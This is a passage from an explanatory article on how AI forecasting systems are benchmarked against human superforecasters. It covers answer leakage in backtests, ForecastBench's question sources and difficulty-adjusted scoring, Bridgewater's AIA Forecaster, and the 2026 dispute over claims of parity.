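| Original 177 | 0.100 | 0.095 |
| Original 177, after Platt scaling | 0.093 | 0.095 |
| Halawi's 324 | 0.195 | 0.141 |

The new questions were harder for both the bot and the crowd, so only the gap between their scores is informative. That gap grew from 0.005 to 0.054, which is almost as large as the difference between the bot's score and 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. Halawi used the same search code, so answers leaked through search could have helped the bot in the retest too.

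Halawi also objected to the assumed knowledge cutoff. GPT-4o had information that Mike Johnson had replaced Kevin McCarthy as Speaker of the US House in late October 2023, which was the subject of a question in the Metaculus dataset. Others found that it also seemed to have information about a November 2023 earthquake, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024). Questions from just after the supposed cutoff were therefore the most suspect, and Halawi's set excluded them.

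Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI 81 Alpha Proteo* (2024) that Hendrycks had run further tests and was confident that no answers had leaked. Mowshowitz gave no details of the tests, but thought Hendrycks had every incentive to be honest because so many sceptics would check the result. Hendrycks conceded that the bot was relatively weak on near-term questions like those on Polymarket. The announcement also cautions that GPT-4o treated Joe Biden as still running for president unless an article corrected the error.

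The dispute was partly about the word "superhuman". Phan and colleagues used it to mean roughly as accurate as a crowd, and compared this to calling image classifiers superhuman even though specially altered pictures can fool them. FutureSearch proposed a stricter definition, under which a superhuman forecaster should consistently beat the crowd on a large random sample of questions from a good forecasting site. One reader thought this standard was unfairly demanding, since the crowd outperforms nearly every person in it. FutureSearch replied that a few people do forecast at roughly that level. It judged that the bots of the time could be better than experienced forecasters, but were very unlikely to be nearly as accurate as the crowd or the top 2% of Metaculus users.

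The criticism had flaws too. FutureSearch first wrote that the bot had been compared with five random human forecasts instead of the crowd, but withdrew the claim when a reader pointed out that the five forecasts came from the bot. Halawi posted his retest as a thread on X, and one commenter wanted someone else to check the method before relying on it. The critics also did not establish how many of the original 177 answers had leaked. Even so, a lead of one question in a backtest with doubtful safeguards is weak evidence, and the retest clearly supports the opposite conclusion. A member of the Metaculus team invited Hendrycks to enter the bot in a live tournament and offered to pay for the model's use.

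### How a backtest gives away the answer

Paleka and colleagues later turned these objections into a general account of how backtests mislead. The most obvious way for later information to leak in is through articles edited after publication. Pages can also carry comments, advertisements or sidebars that are newer than the article, and a search engine may have no record of when a page first appeared. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese group of atomic bomb survivors, and allowed only results from January to September 2024. They found a page dated 14 January that highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee did not announce until October.

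A filter that discards such pages, like the one in FiveThirtyNine, will miss some of them. It can also inflate the model's score by removing misleading evidence. Suppose an article originally predicted that a bill would fail, and its publisher updated it when the bill passed. The original version would have misled forecasters at the time, but the filter discards the updated page, so the model never has to deal with the wrong prediction. Storing copies of pages as they stood on the forecast date avoids this problem.

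Search rankings can leak information even when the pages themselves are old and unedited. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, explained how in the LessWrong thread. If Israel attacks Iran, older articles that predicted an attack gain links and readers, while those that argued against one fall in the rankings or disappear. A model that reads the top results will then lean towards the right answer, even though every page predates the attack.

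Paleka and colleagues found search results that fit this explanation. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became widely known only with the COVID-19 pandemic. A search for "Yamal" limited to the first half of 2022 returned a fan forum's discussion of Lamine Yamal, then a 14-year-old footballer unknown to the general public. These examples are suggestive but not conclusive, because nobody can rerun the search engine of 2018 or 2022 for comparison. A search method that only matches words, like the BM25 formula in Autocast, would not have learned from later events, but it would probably find worse articles.

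Answers can also leak through a model's training data. The stated cutoff may cover only the main training text, with developers later training the model on newer human feedback. Some developers, such as Mistral, publish no cutoff. The instructions a company adds to its chatbot can also contain news. Those for Anthropic's Claude reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a few months between the stated cutoff and the first test question. That is becoming harder because developers now release models sooner after their cutoffs and replace them faster. The remaining time allows for fewer questions, mostly short-term ones.

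The choice of questions can give away answers even if the model's training data and the search results contain nothing about later events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether humans will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller already knows the answer, it must be Yes, because a No could not be confirmed until 2040.

The same logic applies to any backtest that includes questions whose deadlines have not passed. Suppose that in 2023 a forecasting site posts 100 questions of the form "Will X happen before 2030?", and each event has a 20% chance. By the end of 2025, seven of the questions have resolved Yes because their events happened. The other 93 are still open, because a question normally can't resolve No before its deadline. A tester who collects the resolved questions at that point gets seven, all with the answer Yes. On these, the correct forecast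 of 20% has a Brier score of 0.64, while a model that forecasts 99% for every question scores 0.0001. If the tester waited until 2030 and used all 100 questions, the 20% forecasts would score about 0.16 and the 99% forecasts about 0.78.

This can make a model look better than a human crowd, because the crowd made its forecasts before anyone knew which questions would resolve early. Some questions can resolve early only as No. For example, a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100 could resolve by 2025 only if she had died, since she would have turned 100 in 2026.

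Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in the Berkeley team's dataset had resolved early in this way. One was whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. The share was at least 10% in another dataset, PROPHET. The remedy is to use only questions for which the tester could already have confirmed any possible answer, although this leaves fewer questions.

Writing questions after the fact from news articles creates a similar bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such dataset, by Dai and colleagues, includes a question on whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so a forecaster can guess from the question that the answer is Yes.

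To measure how much such clues reveal, Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on questions from several sources. The model was given no news and could not have known the outcomes, and the yes-or-no questions were balanced so that guessing would be right half the time. It correctly answered more than 80% of the news-based yes-or-no questions by Dai and colleagues, compared with 55% of Metaculus questions and 59% of Manifold questions. Most of its success on the news-based questions therefore came from their wording. Adding altered versions of the questions that have the opposite answer helps, but many of these are still oddly specific.

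Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that correcting these flaws would overturn any published result. A leak that helps all models equally might also leave their ranking unchanged. Comparisons with people are more vulnerable to leaks because the human forecasts were made before the answers existed.

### What live tests do not solve

Asking about the real future removes these leaks, but the questions may still depend on one another. Metaculus once asked, separately for each of 15 countries, whether the country would confirm infections with a strain of mpox before 2025. Most answers would be Yes or most would be No, depending on whether the virus spread widely, so the 15 questions are a weaker test of forecasting skill than 15 unrelated ones would be.

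Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking* proposes giving less weight to related questions. In a group of N logically related questions, each gets the weight

log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1)

Three related questions count for half each, or 1.5 in total, and a group of 64, one for each team in a basketball tournament, counts for about six. The formula is a judgment call, and it affects the rankings. In an interim ranking from September 2024, weighting lifted one Metaculus bot from 13th place to 6th, partly because three of its worst results were on geomagnetic storms, and dropped another from 18th to 36th.

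Dependence between questions also rewards bold bets, such as assuming that one candidate will win a presidential election. Paleka and colleagues give a simpler example with coins. A hidden fair coin decides whether all the later flips come up heads with probability 2/3 or 1/3. An honest forecaster, who cannot see the hidden coin, gives heads a 50% chance every time and gets an average logarithmic score of −0.69 per flip (closer to zero is better). A gambler who always gives heads a 2/3 chance gets −0.64 if the later flips favour heads and −0.87 if they favour tails.

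The gambler's average over both cases is about −0.75, so honest forecasting is the better policy. But if a second gambler always says 1/3, one of the two gamblers will almost certainly beat the honest forecaster over a long series of flips. Adding more questions does not prevent this if they all depend on the same hidden coin.

Wrongly resolved questions can also penalise honest forecasts, especially under the logarithmic score, which sets no limit on the penalty for a confident error. Paleka and colleagues show this for a simple case in which true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and testers record a share η of the answers the wrong way round. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities can then improve the expected score by never reporting a probability below a fixed lower limit or above a fixed upper limit. The best lower limit is 2η/(1 + 2η), and the best upper limit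 is 1 minus the lower limit. With 5% of answers wrong, the forecaster would report about 9% for anything less likely than that, and about 91% for anything more likely than 91%.

### Testing forecasts without outcomes

Forecasts can also be tested without knowing outcomes, by checking whether related probabilities are consistent. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, and two events together cannot be more likely than either alone. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) automated this kind of test in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. Their test generates sets of related questions, collects a model's forecasts and measures how badly they conflict. The measure is based on arbitrage, a set of trades that makes a profit whatever happens.

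A FiveThirtyNine user found such a conflict by hand. According to the LessWrong thread, the bot gave Iran a 35% chance of possessing a nuclear weapon before 2030 but a 30% chance before 2040. Anything that happens before 2030 also happens before 2040, so the second probability should be at least as high as the first.

Suppose the bot had to trade at its own probabilities, using contracts that pay one dollar if the event happens. A trader sells it the 2030 contract for 35 cents and buys the 2040 contract from it for 30 cents, keeping 5 cents. If Iran gets the weapon before 2030, both contracts pay and the payments cancel. If Iran gets it between 2030 and the end of 2039, only the trader's contract pays, and the trader gains another dollar. If Iran doesn't get it before 2040, neither contract pays. The trader therefore makes at least 5 cents in every case, and this guaranteed profit measures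 the inconsistency. The bot could also have improved its combined Brier score, whatever happened, by answering 32.5% to both questions.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues found that models with more consistent forecasts tended to have better Brier scores on resolved questions. Measuring consistency can therefore give testers an early indication of forecast quality on questions that will stay open for years. The correlation may arise simply because stronger models are better at both logic and forecasting, in which case training a model to be consistent would not necessarily make it more accurate.

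A consistent forecaster can still be badly wrong. Probabilities of 90% before 2030 and 95% before 2040 would pass the check on Iran even if little evidence supported them. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, asked FiveThirtyNine about Próspera, a small charter city in Honduras. The bot gave a 35% chance that the city would have at least 1,000 inhabitants in 2027, and the same chance that it would have 100,000 in 2028. A city could in principle grow a hundredfold in a year, so these forecasts are logically consistent, and only someone who knows how cities grow would see that they are absurd.

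## ForecastBench: questions whose answers nobody knows yet

In September 2024, the month FiveThirtyNine was released, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, introduced a live benchmark with new questions every two weeks. In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) justify this design by arguing that backtests can leak answers and that their questions become outdated. They add that developers have a financial incentive to exaggerate their results, which is harder to do when nobody knows the answers yet.

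### Where the questions come from

Every day at midnight UTC, a program gathers new questions from nine sources and checks which old ones have resolved. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, sorts the questions by topic and removes poor ones. In 2024 the question bank held 6,435 questions.

Four of the sources are forecasting sites: Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative (formerly INFER). Karger and colleagues call questions from these sites "market questions", although Metaculus and RAND combine people's forecasts without trading. The program picks questions with a lot of activity because they tend to be better. One Metaculus question asks whether the Cavendish, the most common banana in Western shops, will make up less than half of world banana exports in any year before 2035. A fungus is spreading through Cavendish plantations, and the plants are clones with no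 resistance to it. A Manifold question asks whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

The other five sources are datasets. The program turns their figures into dataset questions by filling in a template with a name, a current value and a date.

| Source | Contents | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| ACLED | Political violence and protests | Will the Philippines have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December 2025 than in an average 30 days of the past year? |
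| DBnomics | Official statistics | Will the average temperature at Abbeville, in France, be higher on the resolution date than on the forecast date? |
| FRED | US economic data | Will the Cleveland Federal Reserve's 30-year expected inflation rate rise between 28 September 2025 and 28 September 2026? |
| Wikipedia | Records, rankings and similar facts | Will Summer McIntosh still hold the 400-metre individual medley world record on 28 October 2025? |
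| Yahoo Finance | Share prices | Will a company's share price be higher on the resolution date than it is now? |

Dataset questions take almost no effort to write, and they resolve automatically. Many of them call for statistical forecasting more than judgment. For the Abbeville question, the season and past temperatures probably matter more than anything in the news. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) concedes that such questions may seem artificial, but points out that people bet on similar ones, such as the price Bitcoin will reach in a given month.

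ACLED supplied half of the 2024 question bank. To keep it from dominating the test, the program draws an equal number of questions from each source where possible, and spreads each source's questions evenly over topics.

### From question to score

A round now has 500 questions, 250 of each type. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe the schedule in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*. The program draws the questions ten days before the forecasts are due, which leaves time to survey people when the institute wants a human comparison. Teams with models get the questions only at midnight UTC on the due date and have until the end of that day to answer. This short deadline makes answering hundreds of questions by hand impractical.

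Each market question requires one forecast, while each dataset question requires up to eight, for dates 7, 30, 90 and 180 days and one, three, five and ten years ahead, so a full round has as many as 2,250 forecasts. The benchmark may end before the longest-range forecasts can be scored, since its original grant runs only to mid-2027.

Every question also comes with a number that the program records on the day it draws the questions. For a dataset question, the number is the current value of the series, such as the latest inflation rate. For a market question, it is the market price or crowd forecast, which is ten days old by the time forecasts are due. The institute runs its own models with and without these numbers.

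The first question set was twice as large, because it also contained 500 pairs of questions. For each pair, a model had to give the probability that both events would happen, that only the first would, that only the second would, and that neither would. Multiplying the two events' probabilities gives the probability of both if the events are unrelated, such as a record high for the US stock market and a Spanish World Cup win. This would be wrong for a record high and a US recession, because a recession makes the record less likely. Each model had to make about 11,250 forecasts for the larger set, according to slides for the conference version of *ForecastBench*, by Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025).

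Many market questions stay open for years. In the 2024 design, the institute scored an open question by the squared difference between the forecast and the latest crowd forecast, then replaced that score with the Brier score once the question resolved. If a model said 30% and the crowd later said 20%, the provisional score was 0.01. The final score was 0.09 if the answer was No and 0.49 if it was Yes. Provisional scores tend to be lower than final ones because they leave out the uncertainty of the event. Until the question resolves, they also penalise a forecaster who is right to disagree with the crowd.

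Some models leave questions unanswered. In the 2024 design, a missing dataset forecast counted as 50%, and a missing market forecast counted as the market price on the due date. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the second rule may look too generous, but they did not want a model to gain an advantage by copying prices from the sites. The rule used a more recent price than any forecaster had been shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of the benchmark's code and data, compares the due-date price with the ten-day-old price in the prompt on 3,175 resolved questions. Their Brier scores were 0.077 and 0.084, so on average a model would have done better by skipping a market question than by repeating the price in its prompt. According to Dominus, by 2026 a model had to answer 95% of the questions to appear in the ranking, and the institute filled the gaps with 50%.

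A new model enters the ranking 50 days after its first forecasts. GPT-5, for example, first took part on 31 August 2025 and was due to appear on 20 October. The institute found that rankings on market questions had mostly settled after 50 days, although only about 70% of the models in the top quarter at that point stayed there. Only the 7-day and 30-day dataset forecasts have come due by then, so a model's first published score is weak evidence of how well it forecasts over longer periods.

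### The human comparison of July 2024

For the first round, with forecasts due on 21 July 2024, the institute recruited two groups of people to answer 200 of the questions. These were split about evenly between the two types and included no pairs. The first group was 500 members of the public, found through Facebook advertisements and Prolific, a site for recruiting survey participants. Each person spent an hour on 20 random questions, so each question received about 49 forecasts.

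The second group consisted of 39 superforecasters, who had nine days. They too began with 20 questions each, but about halfway through they could see and discuss one another's forecasts and reasons, and answer more questions. Each question received at least three forecasts and eight on average. The institute used the median forecast of each group. The superforecasters' lead over the public reflects more time and teamwork as well as more skill.

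The institute tested 17 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. One prompt asked for a probability straight away, another used the Berkeley system's scratchpad, and a third also supplied articles found with that system's search method. Karger and colleagues ran each prompt with and without the market prices. They also combined the forecasts of three models that used prompts written by superforecasters.

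These are the Brier scores for forecasts up to 180 days ahead. The overall score is the average of the other two.

| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public (median) | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with market prices | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, with market prices | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.128 |
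| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without market prices | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

The best model scored about the same as the public and clearly worse than the superforecasters. Karger and colleagues tested the gap with the superforecasters by resampling the results many times (a bootstrap) and found p < 0.001. The 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.076 to 0.116 for the superforecasters and 0.099 to 0.146 for Claude), but this doesn't weaken the result. Both answered the same questions, so comparing their scores on each question cancels out its difficulty.

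The gap of 0.026 is close to the 0.030 by which the Berkeley system trailed its crowd. The ForecastBench comparison used 498 scores, 422 for dataset questions and 76 for market questions. Most of the dataset questions counted several times, with different dates. The market scores made up half of the overall result.

Seven of the eight model entries in the top ten were given the market prices. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the prices improved the market score from 0.133 to 0.107 and left the dataset score unchanged. The human forecasters who beat the models also had the prices. Dominus found them in the human question set and quotes a superforecaster who thought a price of 36% was "about right".

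News articles did not help. With market prices and the scratchpad, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.127 with articles and 0.122 without them. In the Berkeley study, though, articles had provided most of the improvement. One likely reason is that market prices already reflect much of the news. Articles are also little help on many dataset questions.

The models did even worse on pairs. Karger and colleagues had not asked people about pairs, so they multiplied people's forecasts for the separate questions. This puts the human forecasters at a disadvantage, because it treats the two events as independent even when they are connected. Even so, on single questions and pairs combined, the superforecasters scored 0.076, the public 0.096 and the best model, GPT-4o, 0.130.

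Karger and colleagues also made a first projection of how much training computation a model would need to match the superforecasters. Models trained with more computation tended to forecast better, and extending that trend to the superforecasters' score gave about 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations. The confidence interval ran from about 10²⁶ to almost 10²⁹, too wide to be much use in planning.

### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

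The 2024 comparison was simple because everyone answered the same questions. A model released a year later answers new ones, so its raw Brier score can't be compared with the earlier scores. Murphy estimates that differences in question difficulty account for 62% of the variation in performance on a set of ForecastBench questions from autumn 2025.

The institute changed its scoring in October 2025. The method comes from a report by Kučinskas, Bastani and Karger, *ForecastBench: Updated ranking methodology*. For dataset questions, it treats each score as a sum:

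score of forecaster i on question j = aᵢ + dⱼ + error

Here aᵢ measures how much worse or better the forecaster is than average, and dⱼ is the difficulty of the question. The program estimates a and d together, choosing the values that best fit all the scores. Statisticians call this a two-way fixed effects model. Estimating them separately would make a question look easy if only strong forecasters answered it, and make a forecaster look strong if they answered only easy questions.

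The program then subtracts each question's difficulty from the forecaster's score on that question and averages the differences. It adds back the average difficulty of all questions so that the result looks like an ordinary Brier score.

Suppose forecaster A answers 100 easy questions and 100 medium ones. Forecaster B joins later and answers the same 100 medium questions and 100 hard ones.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Raw average | Adjusted score |
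|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0.06 | 0.14 | – | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Forecaster B | – | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Estimated difficulty | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.14 | – |

A has the better raw average, but B is better by 0.04 on the medium questions, which both answered. The method splits this difference equally, so A is 0.02 worse than the average of the two and B is 0.02 better. The difficulty is then 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04 for the easy questions and 0.24 + 0.02 = 0.26 for the hard ones. The average difficulty is 0.14, so A's adjusted score is 0.14 + 0.02 = 0.16 and B's is 0.14 − 0.02 = 0.12, which puts B first.

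If A and B had no questions in common, the method would need other forecasters to connect them, such as a model that had answered some of A's questions and some of B's. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters share no questions, so their comparison depends entirely on such links. The forecasting company Good Judgment calls the comparison "extrapolated, not head-to-head" in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. The company sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the institute states the same limitation.

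A model's skill must also stay roughly constant for the model to serve as a link. Without search, a model's information about current events becomes more outdated over time, which could make newer questions look harder than they are. That is probably why the institute stops using a model to estimate difficulty once it is about a year past its training cutoff.

For market questions, the market's own Brier score serves as the measure of difficulty. If the price on the due date was 80% and the event happened, the difficulty is 0.04. A forecaster who said 90% gets 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03, and one who said 70% gets 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.05. A negative result means the forecaster beat the market. On the 57 market questions from July 2024 that had resolved by August 2026, the superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market 0.100, so their adjusted score was −0.017 before the program added back the average difficulty.

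The institute uses this method only in its Tournament ranking, where teams may add search, extra training or any other tool. In its Baseline ranking, which covers models without such help, it estimates the difficulty of market questions as it does for dataset questions. The institute told Dominus that the due-date price is a suitable standard for Tournament systems because they have tools and scaffolds. It also argues in its methodology report that a forecaster should rank above the market only by outperforming it.

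To test the new difficulty-adjusted score, Kučinskas, Bastani and Karger simulated forecasters whose true skill they knew and checked how well different scores ranked them by skill. Their measure was rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. Dominus reports that the difficulty-adjusted score reached 0.91, compared with 0.81 for Metaculus' peer score, 0.78 for a score that compares each forecaster with a reference forecast, and 0.64 for the ordinary Brier score.

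The assumption that difficulty affects everyone's score equally may not hold for real questions. In 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions, Dominus found that when the market's score was worse by 0.1, the average forecaster's was worse by only about 0.067. Subtracting the market's full score therefore favours forecasters who got questions on which the market did badly. This hardly matters for the superforecasters, because correcting for their mix of questions would improve their adjusted score by only 0.0006.

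### The results of 2025 and the projected dates of parity

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported the first results under the new scoring. The superforecasters still led with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, and GPT-4, released almost two years earlier, scored 0.131. The gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters was two thirds as large as the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

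The public's median forecast fell from second place to 22nd within a year. The public had made no new forecasts in that time, so the fall reflects better models. The same model can hold several places with different prompts (Claude 3.5 Sonnet took four of the top ten in 2024), so fewer than 20 different models may have overtaken the public.

GPT-4.5 led the other models on market questions, but its prompt included the market prices and it largely repeated them. This copying became central to the disputes of 2026. OpenAI's o3 was the best model on dataset questions. The models in the institute's own tests had no access to news, so Bastani and colleagues thought the results probably understated what a well-equipped system could do.

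Outside teams soon supplied such systems. In early 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that two of these systems shared second place, ahead of the institute's own runs of GPT-5, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The superforecasters led both by 0.017. The AI company xAI gave a preview version of Grok 4.20 access to web search and a tool for running code, then averaged eight forecasts. Cassi, a forecasting company, used a longer pipeline much like the Berkeley system's, with sub-questions, filtered search results and several models. It also had a model reconsider any forecast that differed greatly from the market price, which improved its score by almost 0.01.

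The institute drew a straight line through the scores of the best models over time and extended it to the superforecasters' score. It repeated the calculation as new results came in.

| Projection | Expected date of parity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | November 2026 | December 2025 to January 2028 |
| Early 2026 | November 2026 | January 2026 to November 2027 |
| Around March 2026, Brier score | March 2027 | February 2026 to January 2028 |
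| Around March 2026, Brier Index | May 2027 | April 2026 to May 2028 |

The last two projections use the same results, but Kučinskas and colleagues had switched the ranking to the Brier Index. The switch alone delayed the expected date by two months, because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on the other. They had no strong evidence for preferring either line. The confidence intervals cover only the uncertainty in fitting a straight line to a few models, not the possibility that progress would speed up or slow down.

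In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues had also projected parity for each question type, in March 2026 for market questions and June 2026 for dataset questions. Both dates are earlier than the November 2026 date projected for the overall score. This is possible because different models led on the two types, and overall parity requires a single system that does well on both.

Although the superforecasters' forecasts were fixed, their score also moved, from 0.081 in October 2025 to 0.086 in early 2026, as more questions resolved and the estimates of difficulty changed. In July 2026 the institute announced that models had probably reached parity, which Good Judgment disputed. The announcement came before all four expected dates but within all four confidence intervals.

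## The 2026 finding of parity on ForecastBench and the dispute over it

In November 2025, researchers at the hedge fund Bridgewater announced that their system had matched the superforecasters on ForecastBench. Their evidence was a backtest, as FiveThirtyNine's had been, but a much more careful one. Eight months later the Forecasting Research Institute reported parity in the benchmark's live rounds, and critics soon disputed what the result meant.

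### Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that puts each question to ten agents, all using OpenAI's o3. Each agent chooses its own searches, bases later ones on what it has already found, and gives a probability. A supervisor agent then reads the ten agents' reasoning and looks for disagreements, for example over how often similar events have happened. It runs more searches to settle them and proposes a new forecast. The new forecast replaces the average of the ten only if the supervisor has high confidence in the change. A supervisor that could read the forecasts but not search did worse than a plain average, because it gave outliers too much weight.

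The last step, Platt scaling, raises the odds of the system's forecast to the power √3 (about 1.73), which turns 70% into 81%. Alur and colleagues took this value from earlier work to avoid tailoring it to their own results. They consider the step necessary because language models' forecasts tend to be too moderate, often giving practically certain outcomes only 95%.

They tested the system on the 498 scores from ForecastBench's human comparison of July 2024.

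| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One agent | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten agents | 0.1140 |
| Ten agents and supervisor | 0.1125 |
| Full system, with Platt scaling | 0.1076 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.1110 |

Without Platt scaling, Alur and colleagues' system would have trailed the superforecasters. FutureSearch had earlier raised the question, in relation to FiveThirtyNine, of whether human forecasts would also improve with the same adjustment. Alur and colleagues tested this, and their system kept its lead even when they scaled the superforecasters' forecasts by the amount that improved those forecasts most.

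The lead is small, however, and could easily be luck (p = 0.15). Most of the 498 scores are for dataset questions. If dataset and market questions counted equally, as they do in ForecastBench's own ranking, the lead would shrink from 0.0034 to about 0.0015. On the 76 market questions, the superforecasters were slightly ahead, with 0.0740 against 0.0753.

Some of those 76 scores are probably provisional, because Dominus counted only 57 resolved market questions from that round in August 2026. A system that stays close to market prices gets good provisional scores regardless of how the questions later resolve.

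The Bridgewater team's searches sometimes leaked information from after the cutoff date. A search for the share price of the fashion company Tapestry, with a cutoff of 21 July 2024, returned the July 2025 price from a live display on a web page. The team used a language model to look for such leaks and checked 502 results by hand. They estimate that about 1.65% of all search results leaked later information. The language model caught only 16 of the 25 leaks in the hand-checked sample. But removing everything it flagged changed the Brier score by just 0.0002, and replacing the forecast with 50% on every question with at least five flags changed it by 0.0007.

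The team's experiments are also relevant to a puzzling result from the first ForecastBench round, in which news articles did not improve the models' forecasts. On the 76 market questions, the market price alone had a Brier score of 0.096.

| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Without market price | 0.116 | 0.085 |
| With market price | 0.103 | 0.075 |

Alur and colleagues argue that prices partly make up for missing news, which would help to explain why Karger and colleagues saw no benefit from articles. Yet search improved the score almost as much with the price (by 0.028) as without it (by 0.031). Better searching is probably the larger part of the explanation. Across all 498 scores, agents that chose their own searches scored 0.114, compared with 0.117 for a fixed procedure using the same search service and 0.123 for no search.

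Bridgewater's other test, MarketLiquid, was harder. It used 322 contracts on politics, economics and technology from a prediction market, with forecasts on five dates for each. The system scored 0.126 and the market price 0.111 (p = 0.06). A combination that gave the price two thirds of the weight scored 0.106, better than either alone, so the system's forecasts contained some information that the price did not reflect.

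In a backtest on MarketLiquid, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.108, apparently better than the market. But Alur and colleagues found that 17% of its searches had returned information from after the forecast date, affecting 57% of the questions, and they called the result a mirage. In a small live test in August 2025, which ruled out leakage, their own system scored 0.100 and the market 0.111. The test covered only 64 contracts, too few to show which was better.

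### The announcement of July 2026

In early July 2026, Alexander judged in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that the best bots and the best human forecasters were too close to tell apart. On 16 July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems in the Tournament ranking were now statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

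Cassi's system came closest, with a p-value of 0.41. The values were 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's entries and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. As with the silicon crowd of 2024, these values do not show that the systems are as good as the superforecasters, and the institute did not report an equivalence test. The values near 0.15 are slight evidence that the superforecasters are better.

By mid-September, the superforecasters had an overall Brier Index of 68.9 and the best AI systems had 68.8, according to Harford's Financial Times column *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026). The public scored 62.8, and models without special tuning scored just over 61.

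Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, a result the institute gave particular weight. Dataset questions reward looking up large amounts of data, which suits language models, whereas market questions often require judgment about one-off events.

AI systems had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in a preliminary ranking that covers only those questions. The ranking includes an entry once at least 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, usually about ten days after submission. The institute considers these early results robust, but Good Judgment observed that four Google DeepMind entries ranked above the superforecasters in March 2026 and that three of them had fallen below by mid-April.

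The institute warned that it had last surveyed superforecasters in 2024, that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time, and that scores could change as more questions resolve. It described the results as more consistent with parity than with outperformance. Parity would not contradict Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom Alexander (2026) quotes. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because people are already close to the limit that chance imposes. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November, Alexander wrote that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance", based partly on the July announcement, although the institute had claimed less.

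### A human baseline from 2024

Good Judgment, the main critic, sells superforecasters' services and so competes with the ranked systems. Its *Not So Fast*, published on 24 July, compares the contest to a race that the human side left two years earlier.

The age of the human forecasts matters mainly because the AI systems have answered different questions, so the comparison depends on the institute's difficulty adjustment. For market questions, the adjustment relies on the market price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters each get credit for beating the price on their own questions, which is fair only if the price was equally hard to beat in both periods. Alexander notes that prediction markets have recently grown from an obscure hobby into a multi-billion-dollar industry. If their prices have become more accurate as a result, the comparison understates the newer AI systems' skill relative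 to the superforecasters'.

Good Judgment also argues that the 2024 survey underrated its forecasters because they worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Research from the Good Judgment Project found that teams do better than individuals. The claim that the superforecasters worked largely alone is exaggerated, since they could discuss their forecasts in the second half of the survey. But each question had only about eight forecasters, and Good Judgment says even its basic commissions use at least 16.

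A reader of Bastani and colleagues made the opposite complaint, that the institute was comparing a single model with the median of a crowd. This objection is much weaker now because Cassi and xAI also combine several forecasts.

Another problem is that the superforecasters first saw the dataset questions in 2024, while developers have since had two years to study the templates and the sources used to resolve them. The institute planned to update these questions in autumn 2026. Good Judgment also objects to some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, because they are closer to sports statistics than to the problems its clients bring. This is a good reason not to treat the market score as a pure test of judgment, but it does not show that the comparison favours AI.

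### Copying the market price

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. The model gave exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. Good Judgment complained that the July announcement did not mention this, and that nobody had explored whether the top systems were forecasting independently.

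A high correlation does not prove copying. Dominus found that half of the market questions are priced within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, and any two competent forecasters will agree on most of those. GPT-4.5's exact matches are stronger evidence of copying.

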